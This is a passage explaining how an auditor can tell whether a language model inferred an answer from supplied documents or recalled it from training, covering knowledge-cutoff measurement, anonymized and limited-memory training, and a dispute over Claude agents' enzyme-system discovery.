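An auditor can avoid some of these problems by using facts that did not exist when the model was trained. If, after the model's knowledge cutoff, the company raises paid leave to 34 days, the model can't have learned the new figure in training. This method has the same advantage as an invented manual but uses the company's real rules. However, it works only for new facts. If the latest edition of the manual still gives 28 days, the model can still recall that figure from training because it is the legal minimum.

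The auditor also needs to know the real cutoff. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, measure it with 9,000 multiple-choice questions about Chinese and American finance and economic policy, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. A typical subject is the interest rate decision that a central bank announced that month. The method has four steps:

1. Ask each question three times without documents, and calculate the model's accuracy for each month.
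2. Test whether accuracy is significantly lower in later months than in earlier ones.
3. If it is, fit a curve that stays at a high level until month S, falls in a straight line, and stays at a low level from month B.
4. Repeat the procedure 1,000 times with resampled questions to see how much B varies.

For a month t between S and B, the curve is

accuracy(t) = high − (high − low) × (t − S) / (B − S)

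B is the measured boundary, the first month in which the model's knowledge has reached the low level. These are some of the results:

| Model | Official cutoff | Measured boundary | Middle 90% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
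| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

If Astra's training data had ended on 30 April, its accuracy should have reached the low level in May. The later boundary suggests that the data included some of May's news, although some facts may have become public earlier than the researchers assumed. Sol's boundary is months after its official cutoff, but the estimate is less certain. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the cutoff for reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data. An auditor should use the later date, because a model can recall an answer even from a period its training data covers only patchily.

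The boundary also depends on the subject. For Haiku 5.5, the boundary was March 2026 for questions about market movements and August 2026 for economic policy. A boundary for financial news may not apply to employment law.

Models still give some right answers about material published after the boundary. Sol correctly gave a company's quarterly earnings for 87% of results published before its knowledge began to decline, and for 31% of those published after the boundary. Answers counted as correct if they were within 10% or five cents of the true figure, so some of the 31% were probably good guesses. The safest choice is a document written after the developer released that version of the model, with a closed-book control to catch guesses.

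Developers can also set the cutoff themselves by training a model only on text from before a chosen date. Li and colleagues cite DatedGPT as an example. If the training text is dated correctly, this keeps later events out of a forecast more reliably than telling a model to ignore them. It wouldn't help the auditor with the 28 days, which the model could have learned from older text.

### Models that never learned the facts

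A more drastic approach is to keep most facts out of the weights, so that they have to come from the documents. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, July 2026) did this by anonymizing the training text. Software replaced the names of people, places, organizations and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184. A placeholder stayed the same within a document but not across documents, so the model couldn't collect facts about one person. When someone uses the model, the software anonymizes the question and any documents in the same way, then puts the names back into the reply.

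The researchers trained pairs of models on the same text with and without names. These results are for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2.5 billion tokens. LAMA tests knowledge of simple facts, and SQuAD has questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary text | Anonymized text |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, no documents | 34.5 | 3.7 |
| SQuAD, no documents | 33.1 | 1.7 |
| LAMA, with documents | 42.1 | 46.2 |
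| SQuAD, with documents | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 33.1 | 39.0 |

The anonymized model could recall very few of these facts, but it was better at answering from documents. If a model like this answered correctly with the manual but not without it, the auditor would have good evidence that it had used the manual.

But the researchers left numbers and dates in the training text. A sentence about 28 days of leave in Britain would lose only the word "Britain", so the model could still learn that 28 days of paid leave is common. The software also missed 10% to 13% of names. The remaining everyday knowledge helps the model understand a manual, but it could also affect its judgment of, for example, whether four days off for an emergency is reasonable.

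The model also loses many of the facts it needs for inference. If a placeholder replaces "Lyon" in "The head office is in Lyon", the model cannot infer that the office is in France unless a document includes the city's country. This suits a company that forbids bridging premises, but not one that wants its assistant to supply obvious ones.

The loss in general ability is harder to judge. The anonymized models were worse at predicting their own training text than the ordinary models were at predicting theirs, but they did better on CommonsenseQA and on the tests that supplied documents. All the models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, and the researchers trained them further for each test. Even with documents, the model in the table answered fewer than half of the LAMA questions correctly. Nobody has shown that the method would work for a model as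 capable as a commercial assistant.

Limited-memory language models take a different approach. They look up facts in a database as they write, and their training discourages them from storing those facts in their weights. To check whether this works, Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, also published in July, deleted facts from the database and asked about them in three settings:

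| Setting | Fact in the database? | Can the model look things up? |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | Yes | Yes |
| DEL-ON | No | Yes |
| DEL-OFF | No | No |

In DEL-OFF, a closed-book control, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of 12,228 tests, so the weights seem to have held almost none of these facts. With lookup switched on, it gave the deleted answer in 0.7% of cases with the original database and in 13.6% with the worst of the databases the researchers built. That database contained similar entries that led to the same answer. For example, after the researchers deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model could still find an entry that gave Washington as the seat of the US government.

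The 13.6% is therefore mostly a problem with the database, not evidence of recall. A company might have the same problem if it deleted the leave page from its manual but missed a payroll page that mentions 28 days.

The 0.11% may be too low, because a model trained to look facts up might fail to state a fact stored in its weights when lookup is off. Even with the full database, the model gave the exact answer only about 33% to 46% of the time, depending on the database.

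### The dispute over an enzyme system

Whether a model inferred or recalled something can also matter in scientific research. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defense that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude.

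Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

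If both of Anthropic's statements are correct, the team's conversations could not have reached the agents through training or through the biologists. The agents could have found the system independently, because the evidence for it was in the databases they searched. But the similarity between the two findings doesn't show whether the agents recalled the system or discovered it independently, since either could produce the same report.

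Several records could help:

- **The team's conversations with Claude.** These would show what the team shared and when, and the account settings would show whether Anthropic had permission to train on it.
- **The training records for the model that ran the search.** If they show that Anthropic excluded all user transcripts, that would be stronger evidence than a failed search for the team's exact words. A membership test would probably not settle the question if the model had seen the work only once.
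- **The agents' instructions and logs.** These would show how much people guided the search, which files the agents opened, and what first drew their attention to the enzyme system.

Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team first shared its work. If that model found the same system, the shared work was not necessary for the discovery, although the original agents could still have used it. The team's dated drafts could show who made the finding first, but not whether Claude used them. The team can provide these drafts and its conversations, but only Anthropic can release the training records and the agents' logs.
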